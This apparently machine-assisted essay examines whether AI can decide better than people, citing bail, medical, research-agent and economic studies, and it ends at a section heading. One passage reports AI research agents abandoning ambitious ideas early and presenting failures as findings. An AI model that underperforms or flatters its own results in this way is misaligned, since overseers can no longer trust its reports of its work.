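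The researchers estimated that the program could cut missed court dates by about 25 percent while jailing the same number of people. Alternatively, it could jail 42 percent fewer people without any increase in missed dates. (The published summary calls this a reduction in "crime", but the main calculation counts missed court dates.)

These estimates have a serious weakness, because nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if judges had released them. A judge might detain a man with a clean record because the man said in court that he was leaving the country. The program has only the clean record, and predicts that he will return because other people with clean records did.

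Kleinberg and his colleagues partly solved this by comparing judges who differ in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 15 of those released miss court. A stricter judge releases 80 of 100, and 12 of those released miss court. The court assigns cases more or less at random, so both judges see similar people. The program picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, and the researchers remove them from the count. They know how all ten behaved because the lenient judge released them. If six of the ten missed court, then nine of the remaining 80 did, compared with 12 of the stricter judge's 80, so the program chose better than she did.

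On this test the program did better than the stricter judges. A second program, trained only to predict what judges would do, also made better decisions than the judges, much as Goldberg's formulas had. This suggests that what judges notice in the courtroom misleads them more often than it helps.

But the test works only when the program would jail more people than the judges did. The claim that the program could safely jail 42 percent fewer people depends on an assumption about how those the judges detained would have behaved if released. That claim also comes from a simulation, and real judges can ignore a program's advice. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required its judges to consult a risk score. The law professor Megan Stevenson found that this led to only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits.

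### What more data can't settle

The missing outcomes in New York create an identification problem, which more data of the same kind cannot solve. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue that such problems are a reason to doubt that machines will soon decide much better than people. Charles Manski has worked on identification problems since the 1980s.

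His method begins by asking what the data reveal if we assume nothing about the missing part. In New York, we could ask what share of all defendants would miss court if judges released everyone. About 74 percent went free and 15 percent of those missed court. The 26 percent in jail might all have turned up, or none of them might have, so the answer lies between

0.74 × 0.15 ≈ 11 percent and 0.74 × 0.15 + 0.26 ≈ 37 percent

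The width of this range equals the share of people in jail, so another million cases from the same courts would not narrow it.

Opinion polls are a more extreme case. In an American poll from May 2024 that Dominitz and Manski discuss, fewer than 1.4 percent of the people contacted replied, and 54.4 percent of those who replied supported Donald Trump. Without assumptions about the people who didn't reply, we can say only that his support was between 0.7 and 99.4 percent. Pollsters get a single number by assuming that these people would have answered like similar people who did reply. If we assume only that support in the two groups differs by at most five percentage points, his support was between about 49 and 59 percent, which is useful but doesn't tell us whether he had a majority.

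Stronger assumptions give more precise answers, but we have less reason to believe them. The two economists think that an intelligent decision-maker considers a realistic set of possibilities, without ruling out too much or treating everything as equally open. They found that machine-learning researchers mostly fill in missing data as the pollsters do, and often believe that recording more facts about each person makes the assumption behind this safe. It may not, because some relevant differences between people go unrecorded. For example, economists learn what wage someone would accept only if that person takes a job, and people who turn down low offers may differ from workers of the same age and education in ways that aren't in any database.

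Even when a decision-maker has the right set of possibilities, the best choice may not be obvious. Suppose an old treatment cures 50 percent of patients, and evidence shows that a new one cures somewhere between 30 and 90 percent. A doctor who wants the best worst case will choose the old treatment, because 50 is more than 30. A doctor who wants to minimize her largest possible regret will choose the new one, because staying with the old treatment could mean 40 fewer cures per hundred patients, while switching could mean at most 20 fewer. To calculate expected utility, she would first have to say how likely each value between 30 and 90 is, which the evidence doesn't establish. A computer can apply all of these rules instantly, but decision theorists have not agreed on which one is best.

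Dominitz and Manski conclude that current types of machine will not do better than people at finding believable assumptions, though they don't rule out a future design that would. They base this on how published methods work and did not test a language model on such problems. They also say they found no machine-learning research that uses weaker assumptions, but in 2018 the computer scientists Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou published a method that limits regret when hidden factors may have influenced who received a treatment. Even if machines are no better than people at finding believable assumptions, they could still make better decisions overall by being more consistent elsewhere.

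A stronger reply is that a machine can propose or run experiments to get the data it lacks. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, so the two groups are alike on average and each shows roughly what would have happened to the other under the other treatment. Websites already run thousands of these trials automatically. Dominitz and Manski accept that ideal trials solve the problem of hidden differences between the groups, but say such trials are rare. Patients stop taking their pills or drop out before the end. Some questions don't allow a trial at all. For example, there is only one climate, with only one history, so there is nothing to compare it with. A New York court could learn a great deal by releasing some detained defendants at random, but a machine that recommended this would still need someone's permission.

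### Diagnosing patients

Medicine offers many decisions on which to compare machines with doctors, and most of the comparisons use written cases. In 2025 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an exercise in which a doctor or machine read a short description, then asked questions and ordered tests, each with a price, before naming the disease. Microsoft's system, which used OpenAI's o3 model, was right about 80 percent of the time and spent about $2,400 a case on tests, while experienced doctors were right 20 percent of the time and spent nearly $3,000.

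The doctors were at a disadvantage because they couldn't look anything up or ask a colleague, and most doctors would refer patients like these to a specialist. But AI has also done well on ordinary records. Researchers in Boston gave OpenAI's o1 the notes on about 80 patients who had come to an emergency department. From the first notes alone, it found the right diagnosis, or something very close, for about two thirds of the patients. Two experienced doctors reading the same notes did so for about half.

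In all these tests, a nurse or doctor had already done much of the work by talking to the patient, deciding what was relevant and writing it down clearly. All the journal's patients also had something seriously wrong with them, so the exercise can't show how often a system would send healthy people for frightening and expensive tests.

People using a language model can fail to identify an illness that the model would identify from a full written description. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the British public invented medical cases and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People who chatted with the same models did so less than 35 percent of the time, no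 better than people who used whatever sources they normally would. Those using the models left out important details and often missed the right answer when the model gave it. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

Far fewer tests have involved real patients. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan company, studied 39,849 visits to 15 of Penda's clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an AI assistant that read their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, where red meant they should stop and reconsider. Independent doctors reviewed the records of more than 5,000 visits. Clinicians with the assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Penda estimated that using the assistant across all its clinics would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year.

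It is less clear whether the assistant helped patients recover. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinicians had the assistant said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of these patients would have recovered anyway, so a study would need to be much larger to detect a benefit. OpenAI helped run this test of its own model.

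The best evidence from 2026 comes from a much narrower kind of AI. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women, which reported its final results in *The Lancet* that January, a program gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image, as is normal in much of Europe. Screening with AI found 81 percent of the cancers, compared with 74 percent without it, and gave no more false alarms. Over the next two years, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed a cancer that screening had missed, against 1.76 in the other group. That difference may be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that screening with AI was no worse. Radiologists in the AI group also did 44 percent fewer readings.

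### Research and business

The correct reading of a mammogram eventually becomes known, but researchers, managers and ministers often have to decide which question to ask and when to give up on an approach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on this kind of decision by giving them the central questions of two unpublished research papers, so they could not look up the answers. One question was how to describe and control the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data no longer resembles what a model was built for. The researchers who wrote the two papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

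Each agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for computing. The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The team had asked 12 collaborators for predictions beforehand. Eleven predicted whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, and nine of them had expected that to happen.

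The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas sensible and similar to their own. But the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial datasets, abandoned the ambitious ones when the first results were disappointing, and presented the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, though the instructions encouraged them to use it.

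The agents also failed to follow good advice. Their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance, and by the end it had found many of the faults that the human reviewers did. It listed the fatal faults alongside dozens of trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

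Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own solutions in mind, and some had co-written the study. However, the agents' final reviews of their own work agreed that neither paper was good enough. Companies have released stronger models since then, so the result may not last. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts suggest that agents do much better on open problems when they can check each step, although people chose the problems there too.

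Tests of business decisions are mostly games and exercises. In 2024 researchers at Cambridge had GPT-4o and 344 people run a simulated car company. The model earned more than the best human players on most measures, but the simulated board dismissed it sooner because it coped badly with sudden shocks such as a pandemic. In an earlier experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked management consultants which of a fictional company's brands it should invest in. The sales figures suggested one brand, but staff interviews showed they were misleading. Of the consultants working without AI, 84 percent got the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those using GPT-4. Trials with real companies, such as one that gave an AI adviser to small businesses in Kenya, are still unusual.

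There is some indirect evidence about policy decisions. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. Predicting experimental results is close to what a policymaker needs to do, because an experiment measures what a change causes. But most of these experiments measured what people said after reading a message, and it is much harder to predict how a new tax would change what they do.

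### People and machines together

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were largest in tasks that involved making a decision. The common proposal that people should decide with a machine's help may therefore not give the best of both.

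Whether people and AI together did better than either alone depended on which was better alone. In one experiment, people identified bird species correctly 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent.

A good machine is hard to improve on because overruling it helps only when it is wrong. Suppose a machine answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a doctor overrules it in 50 cases. If she picks those cases at random, she will correct about five errors and introduce about 45, leaving about 860 right answers. To improve on the machine, she must be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. Economists studying an American bail system in which judges see a risk score estimated that about 90 percent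 of judges did worse than the score when they overruled it. The remaining 10 percent did better, which suggests that some people can recognise cases the score gets wrong.

Doctors have similar trouble with language models. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those who couldn't scored 74, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. Many doctors used it like a search engine or dismissed its answer when it disagreed with theirs. But trusting AI more doesn't always help. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, researchers planted errors in the AI's advice on half the cases. Doctors who saw the flawed advice scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those who saw correct advice.

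Better results seem to come from changing how the work is divided. In another 2025 trial, doctors entered their own reasoning into a system, which then listed the points where its analysis matched theirs and where it differed. These doctors scored 82 to 85 percent, compared with 75 percent for doctors using ordinary reference material. The Swedish mammogram program selected which images should get a second reading, a task that machines can do well and that radiologists had never had time to do.

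### When people disagree about the goal

There is good evidence that machines can decide better than people when the decision is one that people make thousands of times and can score afterwards, like reading a mammogram or predicting who will come back to court. Training a machine and checking whether it works both require those scores. There is hardly any comparable evidence about decisions such as whether to go to war or rewrite a constitution. Each of these happens once, nobody sees how the alternative would have turned out, and historians may still disagree a century later about whether the choice was right.

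Even the bail program leaves one decision of this kind to people. With it, New York could have about 25 percent fewer missed court dates with the same number of people in jail, 42 percent fewer people in jail with the same number of missed dates, or something in between. The best choice depends on how many missed court dates are acceptable to keep one more person out of jail before trial. New Yorkers disagree about that, and data from the 758,027 cases can't settle it.

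## How much more intelligence can achieve

Even a machine that decided better than people about everything would not necessarily end war, disease or poverty. The optimistic argument is that civilisation is a product of intelligence, so much more intelligence could remove the problems civilisation still has. Intelligence was necessary for civilisation, because without it there would be no farms, hospitals or parliaments, but that doesn't show it is sufficient for everything we still want.

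People with brains much like ours have existed for around 200,000 years, but they have built cities only in the last 6,000 or so. Much of the difference comes from knowledge that each generation inherited from earlier ones. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior, in a place where the local Yandruwandha people lived well. The two men copied them in eating a fern called nardoo, but didn't prepare it safely, and they grew weaker and died. They were intelligent, but they didn't know a recipe that other people had worked out long before. Civilisation also took labour, energy, institutions such as courts and schools, and a lot of time.

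A machine that had read everything would have much of this accumulated knowledge, and copies of it could do a lot of desk work. It would still need energy, materials and people's cooperation. People have often already solved the problems that needed only cleverness, so the problems that remain probably depend more on other things than the solved ones did.

### Returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much extra output a farm or factory gets from one more worker or machine. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests asking the same question about intelligence. The returns to intelligence are how much faster or better a task gets done when someone applies more thinking to it and everything else stays the same.

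He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then lists five things that could limit what these copies achieve:

1. The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
2. The need for data. Particle physicists already have many theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
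3. Intrinsic complexity. Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
4. Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments change slowly. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both work.
5. Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time and treats only physical laws as absolute. An intelligent enough system could help build a larger particle accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals. He therefore rejects the ideas that superintelligence would transform the world within days or that it would add very little.

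His optimism rests mainly on biology, where he used to work. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He gives three reasons to think that ingenuity limits the rate of these discoveries. A small number of researchers make most of them, often the same people repeatedly. Many of the projects had little money or began as afterthoughts. And scientists could often have made the discovery years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

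Amodei guesses that AI could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because too many experiments and instruments would have to work the first time.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because part of the 25-year delay was a wait for data. In 2005 researchers worked out that CRISPR was probably an immune system by matching bacterial DNA against viral DNA in public databases, which had been nearly empty in the 1980s. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, though he says he usually avoids talking about AI's benefits for that reason.

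### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a research project takes ten years, half of it spent thinking and half spent waiting for experiments. A machine that thought infinitely fast would remove five of those years, so the project would go only twice as fast. If thinking took nine of the ten years, one year would remain and the project would go ten times as fast. In general,

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ k)

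where f is the share of time spent thinking and k is how many times faster the thinking becomes. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning in 1967 to argue that adding processors to a computer has limited benefits.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
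| 90 percent | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99 percent | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If thinking takes up half the time, making it ten times faster provides nearly all of the possible benefit. Amodei's tenfold acceleration could come from faster thinking alone only if thinking took up at least nine tenths of the time, which is hard to believe of laboratory biology. He must therefore be relying on AI to reduce the time spent on experiments too, either by needing fewer of them or by making each one quicker.

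### Why returns might level off

The same idea applies to a whole economy. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu set it out in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), a working paper for the Brookings Institution in Washington. They divide production into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. The intelligence sector contains everything that someone could do remotely, so surgery counts as physical even though it takes a lot of thought. Total output is

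Y = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where P is what the physical sector produces, I is what the intelligence sector produces, and τ is the weight on the physical side. The number ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). An elasticity of 0.6 means that when intelligence becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to physical production, businesses use only about 0.6 percent more of it relative to physical production.

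The elasticity decides the result. Suppose the two sectors have equal weight, each starts at 1, and only intelligence grows. Total output then rises from 1 to these levels:

| Increase in intelligence | Output if the elasticity is 0.6 | Output if the elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.6 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.8 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2.83 | Unlimited |

When the elasticity is below 1, the two sectors depend on each other, and adding intelligence only moves output closer to a ceiling. When it is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. Kording and Marinescu use cooking as an example of a task with a ceiling. A better recipe improves dinner, but somebody still has to cook it, and no recipe they know of makes food dramatically more enjoyable.

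Nobody has measured how easily intelligence can substitute for physical production. Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6 because that is a typical estimate for machinery and workers in American manufacturing. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy could reasonably argue that software will replace physical work more readily than machinery has replaced workers, and point to video calls, which already replace some flights.

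The ceiling on output can also rise, and it doubles if physical production doubles. According to Kording and Marinescu, the capital that American businesses use, such as buildings and machines, grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024. If all physical production grew that fast, the ceiling would take about 21 years to double. Cheap, capable robots could shorten that time a great deal, but robot prices fall much more slowly than AI prices. An average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, while the price of a given AI task was recently halving about every six months.

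Kording and Marinescu also point to evidence of diminishing returns. Research productivity, the progress each researcher contributes, has been falling by 8 to 10 percent a year. Computers and the internet never added more than about one percentage point to annual economic growth. Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time.

These findings are consistent with a limit on what more intelligence can achieve, but they don't show that one exists. The chatbots were early models, and many companies had barely begun to use them. Because research productivity is falling, a field needs twice as many researchers every seven or eight years to keep progressing at the same rate. The number of human researchers can't double that often for long, but a field could maintain its pace if the number of AI researchers grew much faster.

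### Thinkism

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly, who helped found *Wired* magazine, objected to the idea that a superintelligent machine would quickly solve everything. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and contemplating all the existing research, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Biologists have to run the experiments, and greater intelligence doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Likewise, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

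Kelly accepted that AI would accelerate science, but he criticized a story in which a new superintelligence solves protein folding in a few hours, orders some proteins by post and has working nanotechnology within days. The protein-folding part has since partly come true. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to predict the shapes of most proteins about as accurately as many laboratory methods can measure them. But it learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. Kelly was right that somebody had to collect the data first, but he underestimated how much a machine could get from existing data.

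Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, tried to work out how much better judgement could speed up a series of experiments. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), he imagines a researcher who sometimes spots the best experiment to do next and otherwise picks one at random. The chance of choosing a useful experiment is

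β + (1 − β) × r

where β is the chance of spotting the best one and r is the share of all possible experiments that would be useful. Suppose 1 in 100 would be useful. An ordinary researcher with a β of 0.1 chooses a useful one about 11 percent of the time. A perfect researcher always does, and so makes progress about nine times as fast. However rare the useful experiments are, the advantage can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.1, or ten times.

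Luuk then ran simulations. When each test took one unit of time, a perfect researcher finished in 9.4 units. When each took 100 units, the same researcher needed 902. Both totals are about the time nine tests take, and perfect judgement could not reduce them further. Requiring permission for some of the steps further reduced the advantage of intelligence. When tests were fast, a researcher with a β of 0.9 was 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one if no steps needed permission, and 2.8 times as fast if some did.

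The tenfold limit follows from Luuk's choice of 0.1 as the ordinary researcher's chance of spotting the best experiment. If that chance is one in a thousand, the limit is a thousandfold. Luuk also fixes the length of each test, so his simulated researchers can't invent faster tests, which is what Amodei considers most important.

Some open-ended problems have no fixed list of experiments or options. The philosopher Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that when many things affect one another, the number of possible outcomes grows so quickly that no physical computer could evaluate them all. A planner checking every combination of yes-or-no factors would need about 1,000 times as much computing power for every ten factors added, so extra computing power would bring steeply diminishing returns.

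But people don't plan by checking every combination, and neither did AlphaGo. Heylighen thinks language models can pick out what is relevant because they learned what usually matters from human writing. His argument rules out a perfect planner, but to decide better than people, a machine would only have to overlook less of what matters than they do.

### Slow adoption

Useful inventions also take time to have large effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from building useful products and from getting people to adopt them. They think adoption usually limits the pace, because people and organisations have to change how they work. Their main historical example is electric power. Factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor, and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, once owners had rebuilt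 their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers.

They expect adoption to be slower still in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous. They also point out that many people can use a technology without using it much. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

New companies can avoid some of this delay by organising themselves around AI from the start, and AI agents can do some of the work of replacing old software. Neither helps much when the obstacle is a regulator, a trade union or a patient who doesn't trust the treatment. But slow adoption only delays the benefits, as it did when factories adopted electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a much better reason to doubt that AI will end poverty in ten years than to doubt that it ever could.

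### Ways round the bottlenecks

Optimists accept that experiments take time, but they think AI could reduce that time in several ways. Suppose the five years of experiments in the ten-year project consist of ten six-month rounds, each depending on the last. An AI that chose its experiments better might need only four rounds. With instant thinking, the project would then take two years instead of five. If the AI also invented an instrument that cut each round to three months, the project would take one year instead of the original ten.

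Simulation can replace some rounds of physical testing. Engineers already test aircraft designs on computers before they build anything. Kelly replies that researchers still have to check a simulation of a cell against real cells, at the speed of real cells. That is true, but once they have checked it thoroughly, they can use it many times.

Robots could run experiments day and night. In a discussion of Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong (*Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*), one commenter estimates that humanlike robots would make physical experiments at least ten times faster than working through people. This may be right for experiments where most of the time is spent waiting for someone to prepare samples, but robots can't shorten the wait in experiments that depend on mice aging.

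Experiments that don't depend on one another can run at the same time. Amodei thinks many, perhaps most, of biology's major discoveries are independent in this way. A single cure might still take years, but AI systems could work on hundreds at once. Parallel work has diminishing returns, because researchers duplicate one another's efforts. Economists represent this by raising the number of researchers to a power of 1 or less, as the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If the power is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast.

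The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think AI could overcome diminishing returns through sheer numbers. They argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that advanced AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's research effort currently grows by less than 5 percent a year, and even at 5 percent it would take about 47 years to grow tenfold. They estimate that the amount of thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount done by people. This has little effect on the total while AI does only a small share of the research, but the effect would quickly become large once AI did as much as people.

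Researchers mostly at Google DeepMind give figures that show how quickly. In *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), they estimate that hardware gets 1.5 times better for its price each year, spending on it grows 2.5 times and algorithms become 3 times as efficient:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

If AI now did 1 percent as much research as people, and its contribution grew tenfold each year (a rounded-down estimate), the two would be equal after two years. After four years, AI would be doing a hundred times as much as people. Because some work would be duplicated, progress might grow only with the square root of research effort. Even then, the hundredfold increase would make progress ten times as fast, only about a year later than without diminishing returns.

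These calculations assume that the extra computing power goes into running more AI researchers, but companies may use much of it for larger models or for serving customers. Spending also can't grow 2.5 times a year for long. Most importantly, the calculations cover only how much thinking gets done. Its results depend on how well thinking can replace laboratories and factories, which Kording and Marinescu could not measure. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science speeding up most, and particle physics and drug development much less.

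They also doubt that a century of progress in a decade would go smoothly, because people would not speed up along with the technology. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The same century produced both penicillin and the atomic bomb. More intelligence may create new problems while it solves old ones, so even a correct forecast of rapid progress would not by itself establish the upside premise.

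### Limits that no intelligence can remove

Mathematics sets some limits on any machine. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no computer program can work out, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. This limit also applies to a superintelligence that runs on a computer. But results like this concern methods that must work in every case, and people rarely need one, just as a programmer only has to know whether her own program will stop.

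Physics limits how much computing can be done with a given amount of energy, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion calculated that a widely used AI chip needs roughly ten million times that minimum. Even the minimum may not be the final limit, because computers could in principle avoid erasing most of their intermediate results.

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, but they say even such a system would not be omnipotent. Nobody can be certain, for instance, that it could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. They think AI systems may improve their successors at an accelerating rate, but they note that growth in natural systems usually slows as it meets obstacles, which produces an S-shaped curve. They don't know at what point AI progress would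 slow.

In a common model, AI improves at a rate proportional to A^r, where A is its current ability. Its ability grows exponentially if r is 1, and reaches infinity at a definite date if r is more than 1. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. He shows that ability can grow this way only if the time that one generation of AI takes to produce the next shrinks rapidly towards zero.

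Suppose the first generation takes a year to produce its successor and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Then

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2 years

and infinitely many generations fit into two years. If no generation can take less than a month, because engineers still have to train and test each model, there can never be more than twelve a year. Improvement could remain extremely fast, but it could not become infinite. Ord expects the most explosive period to end when developers can't shorten the generations any further. That could happen at a level of ability many orders of magnitude above where it started, so the existence of a limit doesn't tell us that superintelligence would be modest.

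Amodei also expects AI to help build better AI, but in a footnote he predicts that this will affect the rest of the world less than people might imagine, because other things will become the limit. A LessWrong commenter replied that nobody can confidently rule out ways round those limits, since AI could put more thought into each one than our whole civilisation has put into any subject. That is a fair objection to calling any particular bottleneck permanent. But even after someone thinks of a way round a bottleneck, it often has to be built and tested. A new particle accelerator, for example, takes years to build after physicists have agreed on the design.

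## Whether it could end disease

Optimists have made their most specific promises about medicine. In October 2024 Amodei predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. That period would begin only once someone had built the kind of AI he imagined, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. He guessed that people would then be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cure most genetic diseases and mental illnesses, prevent Alzheimer's disease, and live to about 150. He warned that the details would almost certainly be wrong. He added in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he had been describing a civilisation that had already dealt with AI's risks.

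One of his predictions is easy to check against his own figures. He thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95 percent or more, and notes that death rates have been dropping by about 2 percent a year. If that continued until 2100, the share of today's death rate remaining would be

0.98⁷⁶ ≈ 0.22

That is a fall of 78 percent. At the same pace, a 95 percent fall would take about 148 years, which is more years of progress than he expects AI to deliver.

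Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has made a bigger claim with fewer details. In April 2025 he told the American programme *60 Minutes* that "one day maybe we can cure all diseases with the help of AI". When the interviewer asked about the end of disease, he replied, "I think that's within reach. Maybe within the next decade or so", according to Fanatical Futurist (2025). His own post about the interview, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*, gave no date and still said "perhaps". By June 2026 the interviewer in *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (2026) was introducing him as someone who believes AI will help cure every disease within a decade.

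Hassabis also said that designing one drug takes ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might reduce this to months or weeks, as CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* reports. But ten years is closer to the time companies spend testing a drug in people after designing it.

### How a treatment reaches patients

Researchers first look for something in the body that drives the disease, then choose a target, usually a protein whose activity a drug could block or increase. Chemists design a molecule that attaches to the target, leaves most other proteins alone and reaches the right organ. Researchers then test it in animals for harmful effects.

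Trials in people come next. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to as many as several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. A regulator then reviews the results. If it approves the drug, somebody has to manufacture it, pay for it and get it to patients.

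The figures below for trials and review come from an American industry group, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, which studied drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. The times for earlier stages are rough estimates.

| Stage | Typical time | Share that move on | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a cause | Years or decades | Varies | Some help with data |
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 3 to 4 years | Varies | Sometimes half the time |
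| Animal tests | 1 year | Varies | Little |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52 percent | Perhaps fewer failures |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29 percent | Unclear |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58 percent | Too few results |
| Review | 1.3 years | 91 percent | Little |
| Delivery | Years | Varies | Little |

A drug that enters phase 1 therefore has about an 8 percent chance of approval:

0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 0.08

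KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* puts the success rate of drugs in clinical trials at around 12 percent and reports that it has changed little in decades. Failures are a large part of why a new drug can cost $2.6 billion, an estimate repeated in Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026). That estimate spreads the cost of failed drugs over the successful ones and includes the return investors could have earned elsewhere.

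### If design took no time

Suppose a company needs 3.5 years to choose a target and design a molecule, 1 year for animal tests, and 10.5 years for trials and review, for a total of 15 years. If AI did the first step instantly and nothing else changed, developing the drug would take 11.5 years, only 1.3 times as fast. Out of every 100 drugs entering trials, 92 would still fail.

AI could also design many more drugs at once, but ten times as many candidates would need roughly ten times as many trials. The industry already spends about $140 billion a year testing drugs in people, according to KSL, so this would cost about $1.4 trillion a year at today's prices. Raising the success rate would be much cheaper. If phase 2 trials succeeded 58 percent of the time instead of 29, the same 100 candidates would produce 16 approved drugs instead of eight.

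In January 2020, the American company Moderna settled on the genetic sequence of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, helped by years of earlier research on related viruses. American regulators authorised the vaccine for emergency use eleven months later. Amodei thinks approval of such vaccines should arguably have taken about two months. But to learn whether the vaccine worked, Moderna had to wait for people in its trial of 30,000 volunteers to catch the disease. In the end, 185 people in the placebo group did, compared with 11 who had the vaccine. A two-month schedule would have meant approving the vaccine without that evidence or infecting volunteers on purpose.

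### AlphaFold and the first AI-designed drugs
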